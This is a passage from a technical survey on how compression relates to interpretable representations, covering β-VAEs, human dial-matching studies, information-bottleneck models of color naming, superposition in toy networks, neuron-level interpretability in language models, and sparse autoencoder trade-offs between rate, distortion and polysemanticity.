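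The β-VAEs did much better, keeping nearly all of the label information at around 20 nats, a quarter of the full information. One model did so with less than a ninth of the full information. The β-VAEs also beat a version of principal component analysis with added noise, so the images' coarse geometry doesn't fully explain the result. On Omniglot, the codes kept information about which of 1,623 characters an image contained somewhat more selectively than information about the alphabet, which they mostly hadn't kept selectively. The effect was still much weaker than for digits.

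The MNIST result is evidence that compression can favor what people notice, at least when the label affects many pixels. It doesn't show that people could find the label in the code. A rate of 17 nats is about 25 bits, so most of the code's capacity may describe other things, such as the slant of the digit or the thickness of the line. The classifier also used all the coordinates together, so it would have worked even if the label information were spread across every coordinate.

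### Tests with human readers

Ross and colleagues' dSprites puzzles, in which people turn dials until one image matches another, test whether the information a model keeps is what people look for. The ranking on dSprites also held for curves that each combined a straight line with a wave. Crowd workers completed 83% of the puzzles with the true factors, 63% with a VAE and 34% with a plain autoencoder. One participant quickly found the VAE's dials for the slope and height of the line but had trouble with "squiggliness".

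MNIST has no known list of true factors. For each of several models, Ross and colleagues gave 15 crowd workers seven puzzles each. The table shows four models with five continuous coordinates each; the last also has a separate control for the digit.

| Model | Puzzles completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 |

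The VAE's information penalty made almost no difference here, although the VAE had done far better than the plain autoencoder on dSprites. The β-TCVAE, which also penalizes dependence between coordinates, did better. The model whose designers had used labels to give the digit its own control did best.

With so few people per model, only the large differences are informative. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they set a very strict threshold for significance. The difference in completion rates between the first and last models narrowly missed that threshold, but the difference in how far people's images were from the target over time met it. They also excluded workers who solved no puzzles, which probably makes the hardest models look easier than they were.

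In a separate session, ten students tried to name the dials as they worked. For the β-TCVAE they wrote labels such as "3-5-6" and "6-7", because turning a dial changed one digit into another. The code mixed information about the digit with the shape of the strokes. For the control trained with labels, the students wrote "number", "digit" or "class". On average, only a fifth of them could name any of the plain autoencoder's dials. Most of those who gave up on finding a meaning turned the dials and watched the match percentage, so people can solve the puzzle without understanding the code.

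More coordinates made the codes harder to understand. With ten continuous dials instead of five, workers still completed 71% of the puzzles for the model trained with labels, but the students' ratings of how well they understood its dials fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Ross and colleagues suspect that a code with 100 coordinates would exceed people's working memory unless only a few mattered at a time.

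Alignment scores are a poor substitute for tests with human readers. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports models that scored almost perfectly on dSprites even though, judged by eye, they had learned only about two of five coordinates well. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) measures interpretability without human readers, using feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of a model contributed to its output. In one of the three studies in *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), 23 people saw an image with two lists of five concepts, each list from a different method, and rated which they preferred. This comparison is useful, but people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them predict what the model will do.

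### Color names as compressed codes

The best argument that compression and human concepts agree comes from languages. A word like "red" covers many shades, so a set of color words is a lossy code. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) examines how close such codes come to the best possible ones. It uses the names that speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies, and of American English, gave to 330 color chips.

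In their model, a speaker has only an approximate color in mind, represented as a narrow Gaussian distribution around one color chip. The speaker picks a word, and the listener infers a distribution over colors from it. A vocabulary's complexity is the information that the word carries about the speaker's meaning, and its accuracy is the information that the word carries about the color. The best vocabularies minimize complexity − β × accuracy, which is the information bottleneck objective with words as the code. As β grows, new color categories appear one after another.

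Zaslavsky and colleagues gave each language its own β and measured how far its color vocabulary fell short of the best one at that β. The average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of common color words. The color categories were also similar to the optimal ones, with an average distance of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 for the earlier theory. They tested each language with a model fitted to other languages, so the match isn't a result of fitting each language separately. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* replicated the main finding with a new implementation, and *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found that names for household containers were near-optimal.

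This is strong evidence that human vocabularies compress well, but the match with human categories comes largely from the error measure. The clouds lie in CIELAB, a color space where distance roughly matches how different two colors look to people. Zaslavsky and colleagues also used the naming data to estimate how often people need to talk about each color. In the warning-light example, this is like starting with the right weight for the light. The result doesn't imply that a network compressing photographs under pixel error would arrive at the same categories. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* uses another target, the kind of object in a photograph, and reports only some success in finding familiar color classes.

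Even with the human color space, many efficient sets of categories are unlike the ones people use. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial vocabularies by placing the center of each category at random. All were close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, and they tended to be more efficient than real languages, yet 38% were clearly unlike any language in the survey. Simulated agents came closer to human vocabularies when they both communicated with one another and passed their words on to new learners. Something besides compression therefore seems necessary to explain why people use the categories they do.

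### Human categories and language models

A more recent comparison seems to contradict the color result. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that language models compress aggressively, while human concepts are statistically inefficient but richer in meaning. The comparison used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. People in those experiments had also rated how typical each item was of its category, with a robin, for instance, rated a more typical bird than a penguin.

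Shani and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points in the same cluster, to group the vectors that represent these words in more than 40 models. They made three comparisons.

The clusters agreed with human categories better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. The average for the models' input vectors is less certain, because the main text gives about 0.45 but no model in the appendix's detailed list exceeds 0.29.

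The models did worse on typicality. If a model organized birds as people do, its vector for "bird" should be closer to its vector for "robin" than to its vector for "penguin". For most models, the rank correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. Older word vectors and some small models did better, with Word2Vec between 0.35 and 0.44. The result suggests that typicality isn't easy to read from these distances, though a model could still represent it in another way.

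The claim about efficiency rests on the third comparison, which scores each grouping by

complexity + β × average squared distance from the cluster's center

where complexity is the information that the cluster gives about the item. Lower is better, and the models' clusters always beat the human categories. But the distances are those between the model's own vectors, and k-means works by making exactly these squared distances small. The human categories had no such advantage.

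Whether a grouping looks efficient depends on what information it is meant to keep. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the sparrow at 0, the bat at 1, the dog at 9 and the cow at 10. K-means groups the sparrow with the bat and the dog with the cow. With β = 1 and complexity in bits, this grouping scores 1.25. The human grouping, which separates the sparrow from the three mammals, scores 12.98 and looks very inefficient. But if the target is whether an animal produces milk, the human grouping has a complexity of 0.81 bits and keeps all 0.81 bits about the target, while the k-means grouping has a complexity of 1 bit and keeps only 0.31 bits.

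The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured human categories against distances that reflect human perception, while Shani and colleagues used distances inside language models, so the same categories can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by the other. Shani and colleagues say that they had no external target and used closeness within clusters instead. Their finding on typicality doesn't depend on this score and still shows a real difference between the models' vectors and human judgments.

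A fairer comparison would use one measure for both. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) did this for color in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*. They had 39 language models name the same 330 chips in English, and the larger models trained to follow instructions generally came closest to English speakers and to the theoretical limit. To check that the models weren't just repeating English usage, they then gave four of the models made-up words attached to colors at random. They showed each model a few examples, had it label all the chips, and gave a sample of its answers to a fresh copy. The prompts described the colors only as numerical "features".

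Over several rounds, the vocabularies of all four models became more efficient and more like human ones, much as people's vocabularies do when they play the same game. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range of complexity in human languages, while the other three ended up with simpler vocabularies. So some models compress more than people, but by this measure people are efficient too. Imel and Zaslavsky don't know where the models' tendency comes from, since nobody trained them on the bottleneck objective. One possible source is their training on human text, in which case part of the categories' resemblance to human ones would again come from people.

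## How narrow layers in ordinary networks mix features

Ordinary training may already compress information usefully, as Imel and Zaslavsky's color experiments hint. If so, adding an information limit might be unnecessary.

### The dispute over a compression phase

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby claimed that deep networks compress their inputs during training. They tracked small networks whose neurons used tanh, a function that levels off near −1 and 1. Each layer's information about the input first rose and then fell, while the layer stayed informative about the label. They interpreted the fall as a compression phase, in which the network discards details that don't help predict the label, and thought it explained why trained networks do well on new data.

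Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the fall came mainly from tanh. Networks with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, generally showed no compression phase, and some of them did just as well on new data. Saxe and colleagues did find that a network could lose information irrelevant to its task, even while its total information about the input kept rising.

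Part of the disagreement is about what such plots measure. An ordinary network's activations are exact numbers, so they usually carry infinite information about inputs that vary continuously. If the inputs come from a finite data set and no two produce identical activations, the information equals the whole uncertainty about the input. For dSprites that would be 13.5 nats in every layer, before and after training, so plotting the information could not show compression in either case.

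To get a number that changes, researchers sorted the activations into bins. Take a single neuron that computes tanh(wx), eight equally likely inputs (±1, ±2, ±3 and ±4) and four bins of equal width between −1 and 1:

| Weight w | Positive inputs give | Information after binning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.38, all in one bin | 0.69 nats |
| 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.76, split between two bins | 1.39 nats |
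| 2 | 0.96 to 1.00, all in one bin | 0.69 nats |

As training increases the weight, the measured information rises and then falls, even though the exact output always identifies the input (2.08 nats). Without tanh, the outputs at w = 2 would be ±2, ±4, ±6 and ±8. Bins of the same width would separate all of them, so the measured information would not fall.

Adding noise to the activations also makes the information finite, but the result depends on the amount of noise. If researchers add noise only to measure the information, the next layer still receives the exact activations, whereas a VAE's decoder receives noisy ones.

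### What reaches a model's outputs

A more practical test is to see what a simple classifier can recover from each stage of a network. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *What do your logits know?* with three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer to, for example, whether it contained a blue sphere. A yes or no carries at most 0.69 nats of information, so almost everything else in the picture is irrelevant to the answer.

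Linear classifiers recovered nearly all of it from the residual stream. Their accuracy was close to the maximum even for the color and number of background objects that the question never mentioned. The main exception was the position of the object in question, which was harder to predict.

The researchers then looked at the logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly contained information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. But when the classifiers also received the logits of other high-scoring tokens, they could identify the blue sphere's material and size and, to some degree, properties of other objects. The pattern was similar for rendered scenes and everyday photographs.

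A classifier's success shows that the information is available, but the model may not use it. Still, these models don't reduce the image to what the question requires before the last step. Fedzechkina and colleagues mention two likely reasons. Layers add to the residual stream without replacing its contents, which tends to preserve information. A general-purpose model also has no single target, because the next question might be about the background.

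### More features than dimensions

Ordinary training therefore doesn't seem to tightly limit the information in a layer, but each layer still has a fixed number of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the data contain more features than a layer has dimensions.

Their input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

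h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the narrow layer. The bias b is a learned constant for each feature. Training minimizes

average of the sum over i of Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i matters.

In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, much as principal component analysis would. When features were usually zero, it represented more than five in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. As sparsity increased, superposition appeared first among the less important features and then among the more important ones.

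Overlapping features interfere with each other, so an active feature makes others look slightly active. Without the ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of representing extra features. With the ReLU, negative interference disappears whenever only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the negative value into zero, the correct answer. The networks therefore often placed features in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions.

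### Two features and one dimension

The smallest example has two features, say mentions of chess (x₁) and mentions of rain (x₂), and a single number h to store them. Elhage and colleagues compare three options: the network can keep only chess (h = x₁), keep only rain (h = x₂), or store both with opposite signs (h = x₁ − x₂).

To work out the losses, let p be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose chess has importance 1 and rain has importance I ≤ 1.

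- *Dropping rain.* The best constant guess for rain is its average. The loss is its variance times its importance, or I(p/3 − p²/4).
- *Sharing, with zero bias.* If only one feature is active, the network rebuilds both perfectly. If both are active, each is off by the smaller of the two values. With chess at 0.8 and rain at 0.3, for example, h is 0.5, and the network rebuilds them as 0.5 and 0. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

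| Chance that each feature is active | Importance of rain | Loss if dropped | Loss if shared | Better code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.107 | 0.213 | Drop one |
| 30% | 1 | 0.078 | 0.030 | Share |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.017 | Drop rain |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 | Share |

When features are rare, the loss from dropping one shrinks roughly in proportion to p, while the loss from sharing shrinks with p², because sharing only does harm when both features are active. Sharing is better when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). That threshold is 57% for equally important features and 16% when rain matters a tenth as much. If rain were the more important feature, chess would be at risk of being dropped.

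The best code changes abruptly at these boundaries, and Elhage and colleagues saw the same kind of change in trained networks. In the shared code, h is polysemantic. Someone who looked only at how far h was from zero would see it respond to both chess and rain, which are unrelated except that they seldom occur together.

### How features divide up the dimensions

With more features, a network also has to decide how much of a dimension each one gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

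Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / sum over all j of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The capacity of feature i is measured as a fraction of a dimension, not in nats. It is 1 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions each have a capacity of 1/2. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

The allocation rule resembles reverse water-filling because it compares how much a little more capacity for each feature would reduce the loss. This marginal benefit must be equal among features with partial capacity, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above the common level at a capacity of 1, and nothing if its benefit is below that level even at 0.

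Splitting a dimension between features can be worthwhile if each additional piece of capacity given to a feature helps less than the previous one. If each piece helps more, the best choice is always to give a feature a whole dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues solved the case of a network that must compute a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features. The result depends on kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian feature and higher for one that is usually zero and occasionally large. Suppose there are two neurons and four features with importances of 2, 1, 0.8 and 0.5. If the features are Gaussian, the two most important get a dimension each and the network ignores the others. If each feature is zero 40% of the time and otherwise Gaussian, the kurtosis is 5, and their formula gives capacities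 of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the most important feature keeps its own dimension and the next two share one.

Rotating all the directions together does not change these capacities. Features can therefore be perpendicular to one another and still be spread over several neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic without superposition.

### Why the two kinds of limit pull in different directions

A tight limit helped to separate factors in a β-VAE but favors mixing them in the toy model, because the two limits restrict different things. The β-VAE that Burgess and colleagues trained on dSprites was penalized for every nat but had spare coordinates, so packing two factors into one coordinate would not have reduced the penalty. The toy model has no limit on nats, because h is an exact number, but it is short of dimensions, and one reserved for chess would go unused on every passage that doesn't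 mention chess.

dSprites also differs from text in that every image has a position and a size, so two factors in one coordinate would interfere in every image. Most things a text could mention are absent from any given passage, so their features can share a coordinate with little interference.

Superposition in narrow layers therefore isn't evidence that information limits fail to produce aligned features. But an encoder with an information limit might well still mix features if they are sparse and outnumber its coordinates, since independent noise doesn't add dimensions.

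### Measuring superposition as compression

The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers can't calculate capacities directly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the amount of superposition from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a layer. They calculate the share pᵢ of total activation that belongs to each feature, and then

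F = e^H(p), where H(p) = −(sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is the effective number of features, and ψ is F divided by the number of neurons. Five equally active features in two neurons give F = 5 and ψ = 2.5. If one of the five accounts for 60% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F falls to 3.4 and ψ to 1.7. Bereska and colleagues interpret values of ψ above 1 as lossy compression, because features must then interfere with one another.

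On toy models with known features, the estimate correlated with the true amount of superposition at 0.94. Networks compressed from algorithmic tasks had a ψ of at most 1, probably because their inputs were not sparse. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the effective number of features peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined.

The entropy in the formula measures how evenly activation is spread over the features, not how much information the layer carries about its input, so a layer with ψ = 2 doesn't necessarily carry more information than one with ψ = 1. The estimate also depends on the sparse autoencoder finding the right features.

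Two of the experiments examined how changes to training affect mixing. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced superposition. However, Bereska and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar noise made neurons more polysemantic by forcing the network to store features redundantly. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, increased the number of effective features on simple tasks when the network had ample capacity, but reduced it on complex tasks or in small networks.

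### Readable neurons in unmodified language models

Several studies from 2026 suggest that many individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than superposition gave researchers reason to expect.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for a given task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B openings such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They kept only the neurons that seemed most important and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost perfectly, so the neurons were as efficient a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

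Earlier comparisons favored sparse autoencoders partly because those comparisons examined the output of the whole MLP. Arora and colleagues examined the neurons inside it, just after the nonlinearity, and needed about a hundredth as many units. They attribute this to the nonlinearity acting on each neuron separately, which gives the layer preferred axes. Independent noise plays a comparable role in a VAE. A small set of important neurons is easier to study, but the grammar test doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

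*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), from researchers at the AI company Goodfire, makes that stronger claim as a "working hypothesis" based on image and language models. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and about another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

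Cammarata also challenges the idea that narrow layers lead to mixing. Versions of an image model that differed 300-fold in size were all broadly readable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts, such as cars in general, while a larger model had separate neurons for many specific cars. These coarser neurons are more like the words in a language with few color terms than like the chess and rain neuron. But these models used an improved design, and the last layer of the original version had almost no readable neurons.

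Researchers disagreed about the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, though the comparison was with random text, which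 makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic and that the descriptions work best for strong activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* is less favorable, reporting that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently responded to other concepts, although different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest why one neuron can look both messy and clean. They studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires, whereas earlier work mostly studied which inputs make it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In about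 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

That figure and Cammarata's 90% do not rule out one kind of superposition. In the chess and rain example, positive values of h stand for chess and negative values for rain. Each sign represents only one feature, and h never represents both at once, so this shared code could pass either test.

The narrow layer in the toy model has no nonlinearity of its own, so it resembles the residual stream more than the inside of an MLP. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this kind of compression probably occurs in the residual stream, where it is needed much more, but that also using it in the MLP neurons would create too much interference. If so, a model can have both readable MLP neurons and superposition.

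### What is left for an information limit to do

If most MLP neurons already have meanings that people can state, researchers don't need an information limit to create them, but the number of neurons is still a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% loss criterion to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read that many descriptions to understand one token, even if each one is clear. A grammar test that needs only 200 neurons is a much narrower task than predicting ordinary text.

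Readable neurons also don't replace every trained tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that unmodified neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

The case for limiting information during training therefore depends more on reducing how much there is to interpret than on making each neuron interpretable. Limiting information could also help with the residual stream, which has no preferred axes of its own and is where superposition remains most plausible.

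## Sparse autoencoders as codes, and why the shortest description can mix concepts

Researchers who want readable features from the residual stream usually search for them after training, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a kind of code whose message is the set of active features. This view helps explain why SAEs often find readable features, and why they sometimes combine several concepts into one feature. When concepts often occur together, combining them can shorten the message.

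### What a sparse autoencoder minimizes

An SAE takes an activation vector x from a trained network and computes

z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The code z has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, usually many more than x has dimensions, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each active feature adds its own direction, a column of W₂, to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes

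average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

The original penalty, L1, is the sum of the activations' sizes. Bereska and colleagues treat this sum as a budget that the features share. TopK SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the K largest entries of z. For both, L0 is the average number of active features per input.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the dictionary, and the sender transmits only the active features. L0 then serves as the rate and the squared error as the distortion. But L0 counts active features instead of measuring information in nats, so an SAE with a separate dictionary entry for every possible input could reach an L0 of 1 with no error, even though we would learn nothing from its features.

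### Counting bits instead of features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure the message in bits. They follow the principle of minimum description length, which recommends the shortest description among those that are accurate enough. The full description includes the decoder as well as the codes. Since the sender transmits the decoder only once, its share of the cost per token shrinks as the data grow, and they leave it out. With D features in the dictionary and B bits for the strength of each active one, the length is at most about

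L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Naming an active feature takes log₂ D bits. For the small language model GPT-2, they compare three codes, using 7 bits for each strength:

| Code | Calculation | Published bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 65 of 25,000 features active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 7 × 1,999 | 13,993 |

The last figure doesn't follow from the formula, which adds B and log₂ D. Naming one of the possible texts takes 1,999 bits, so the total should be 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact. A stronger objection to the third code is that the formula doesn't count the bits needed to store its dictionary of about 10⁶⁰² entries.

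Ayonrinde and colleagues then trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities on MNIST's handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. Very sparse, wide SAEs had features that looked like whole digits, while dense, narrow ones had features that looked like small fragments of almost any digit. The SAE with the shortest code was in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This suggests that a short description can also be readable, although the experiment used a single simple data set and the researchers judged the strokes by eye.

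Ayonrinde and colleagues don't think a short code is enough. People must also be able to understand its features separately, so that explaining several active features together amounts to explaining each in turn, as with the words "big", "blue" and "ball". They call this independent additivity. A decoder that adds one vector per feature satisfies this condition, even if one of those vectors combines the directions for chess and rain. The condition therefore doesn't ensure that each feature stands for a single concept.

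### When a joint feature shortens the message

Their own example shows how a short description can lead to joint features. Suppose an input can be red, a triangle, both or neither, and each property is present 10% of the time. One SAE has a feature for "red" and another for "triangle". A second SAE has three features that are never active together: "red only", "triangle only" and "red triangle". Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly. The description length is the sum of the uncertainties about whether each feature is active.

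| Inputs that are red triangles | L0 with two features | L0 with three | Bits with two features | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

L0 is always lower with the joint feature, because one active feature replaces two, but the description is shorter only when the properties occur together often enough. Minimizing description length therefore prevents some needless joint features, but not all.

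The saving in the second row comes from describing each feature separately. A code that modeled the dependence between features would need 0.68 bits with either dictionary. But independent additivity requires separate descriptions, so the condition meant to keep features readable also favors a joint feature. Träuble and colleagues found a similar pressure in VAEs, where a reference distribution with independent coordinates favors mixing correlated factors.

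### Polysemanticity as a third quantity

In May 2026, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, made the conflict explicit. They assume that each input is a sum of true concept directions and define an SAE's polysemanticity as

P = average over features of (1 − largest squared cosine with any concept)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. A feature that points in the same direction as one concept, or in the opposite direction, contributes 0. An equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 1/2 with each, so it contributes 0.5. An equal mixture of four perpendicular concepts contributes 0.75.

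They then ask for the lowest L0 that any SAE of a given kind can reach if its error is at most D₀ and its polysemanticity at most P₀. Their main theorem is that lowering P₀ can never lower this minimum. The same holds for the smallest error at a fixed L0. The proof takes one step, because a stricter limit on P leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set cannot beat the best of the larger set that contains it.

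This theorem makes no assumptions about the concepts, but it is also weak. The same proof would work for any other property of an SAE, and it allows the extra cost to be zero. To find out when there is a cost, Mencattini and colleagues use a toy model with four assumptions:

- The concept directions are perpendicular.
- The SAE has no bias terms.
- If the SAE has no mixed features, its encoder and decoder use the same directions. They prove that this one loses nothing in their model.
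- Each feature includes a given concept fully or not at all.

Concepts in the model are also either present or absent, with no differences in strength.

### The rule for three concepts

Take three concepts, i, j and k, and an SAE with only two features, both of which can be active at once. Let p_ij be the share of inputs that contain i and j but not k, and define the other shares the same way. Each concept the reconstruction misses adds 1 to the squared error.

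Suppose first that the SAE has separate features for j and k. It misses i whenever i is present, so its error is

p_i + p_ij + p_ik + p_ijk

Now suppose that it has a joint feature, active only when i and j are both present, and a separate one for k. It misses a concept whenever just one of i and j is present, so its error is

p_i + p_ik + p_j + p_jk

The joint feature gives the smaller error when

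p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk

The left side is the share of inputs that contain both i and j, and the right side is the share that contain j without i. Merging i and j therefore shortens the description when i is present in more than half of the inputs that contain j.

For example, let i be thunder, j lightning and k chess. In both rows below, thunder appears in 8% of passages, lightning in 9% and chess in 10%.

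| | Thunder only | Lightning only | Both | Chess only | Error, separate features | Error, joint feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often together | 2% | 3% | 6% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Seldom together | 6% | 7% | 2% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.13 |

In the first row, the joint feature also reduces L0, from 0.19 to 0.16. Without mixed features, error and L0 in this model always add up to the average number of concepts present, here 0.27, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. The joint feature lowers the total to 0.21.

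Mencattini and colleagues stress that the cause is how often concepts occur together, not whether they are correlated. Thunder and lightning are correlated even in the second row, since by chance they would share only 0.7% of passages, yet separate features are better. If all three concepts were independent and each appeared in 60% of passages, the joint feature would have the lower error, 0.48 against 0.60. The distinction matters less for rare concepts, because a rare concept can accompany another more than half the time only if the two are strongly correlated.

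The trade-off also appears when concepts aren't perpendicular. Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, so the concepts' directions had to overlap. At a fixed sparsity, reducing polysemanticity still increased the error.

### Whether interpretability scores follow the theory

The true concepts in a language model are unknown, so researchers have to rely on substitutes for P. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects several such scores and applies them to more than 200 SAEs. Automated interpretation, like the test that Tigges and colleagues used on neurons, measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. Sparse probing tests how well one or a few features identify a known concept. Two other scores are measured after switching off the features most closely related to a concept.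 Targeted probe perturbation checks whether this harms the detection of that concept and not of others, and spurious correlation removal checks whether it stops a classifier of professions from relying on an unwanted cue, such as gender.

Mencattini and colleagues checked nine SAEBench scores against their theory, using SAEs trained on Google's Gemma model. They compared pairs in which one SAE did at least as well as the other on both L0 and error, and better on at least one. Under their theory, the SAE that does better on these measures should be more polysemantic. A score's violation rate is the share of pairs it ranks in the opposite order, so a perfect score would have a rate of 0 and random guessing would have a rate of 0.5.

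| Score | TopK SAEs | ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Only one of the nine scores beat chance on both kinds of SAE, and not by much. It measures how often several narrow features replace a broad one. The automated interpretation score takes the most compute and did worst. Mencattini and colleagues suggest that it may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity.

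But the score may be sound and the theory may not apply to these comparisons. The theorem is about the best SAE of a given kind under each pair of limits, so it doesn't determine how any two trained SAEs should compare. A badly trained SAE can have more active features, more error and more mixing at once.

Differences in width make this more likely. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, and found that both reconstruction and automated interpretation generally improved with width. A wide SAE can therefore have both lower L0 and lower error than a narrow one. By the audit's criterion, the wide one should then be more polysemantic, although its extra features make merging concepts less necessary. If many of the pairs compare different widths, even a sound score would have a high violation rate.

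Automated interpretation also measures something different from P. A feature for thunder and lightning together is inspectable but not factor-aligned. Its P is 0.5, yet it should score highly because it is easy to describe and the description would predict well when the feature is active.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) separately compared benchmark scores with the true features in synthetic data. Across 35 SAEs, sparse probing scores generally rose with how well the dictionary matched the true features, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal did badly. At some settings both scores fell as training went on, and spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Automated interpretation gave stable results when repeated, but Chanin could not compare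 them with the truth because synthetic features have no meaning that a language model could describe.

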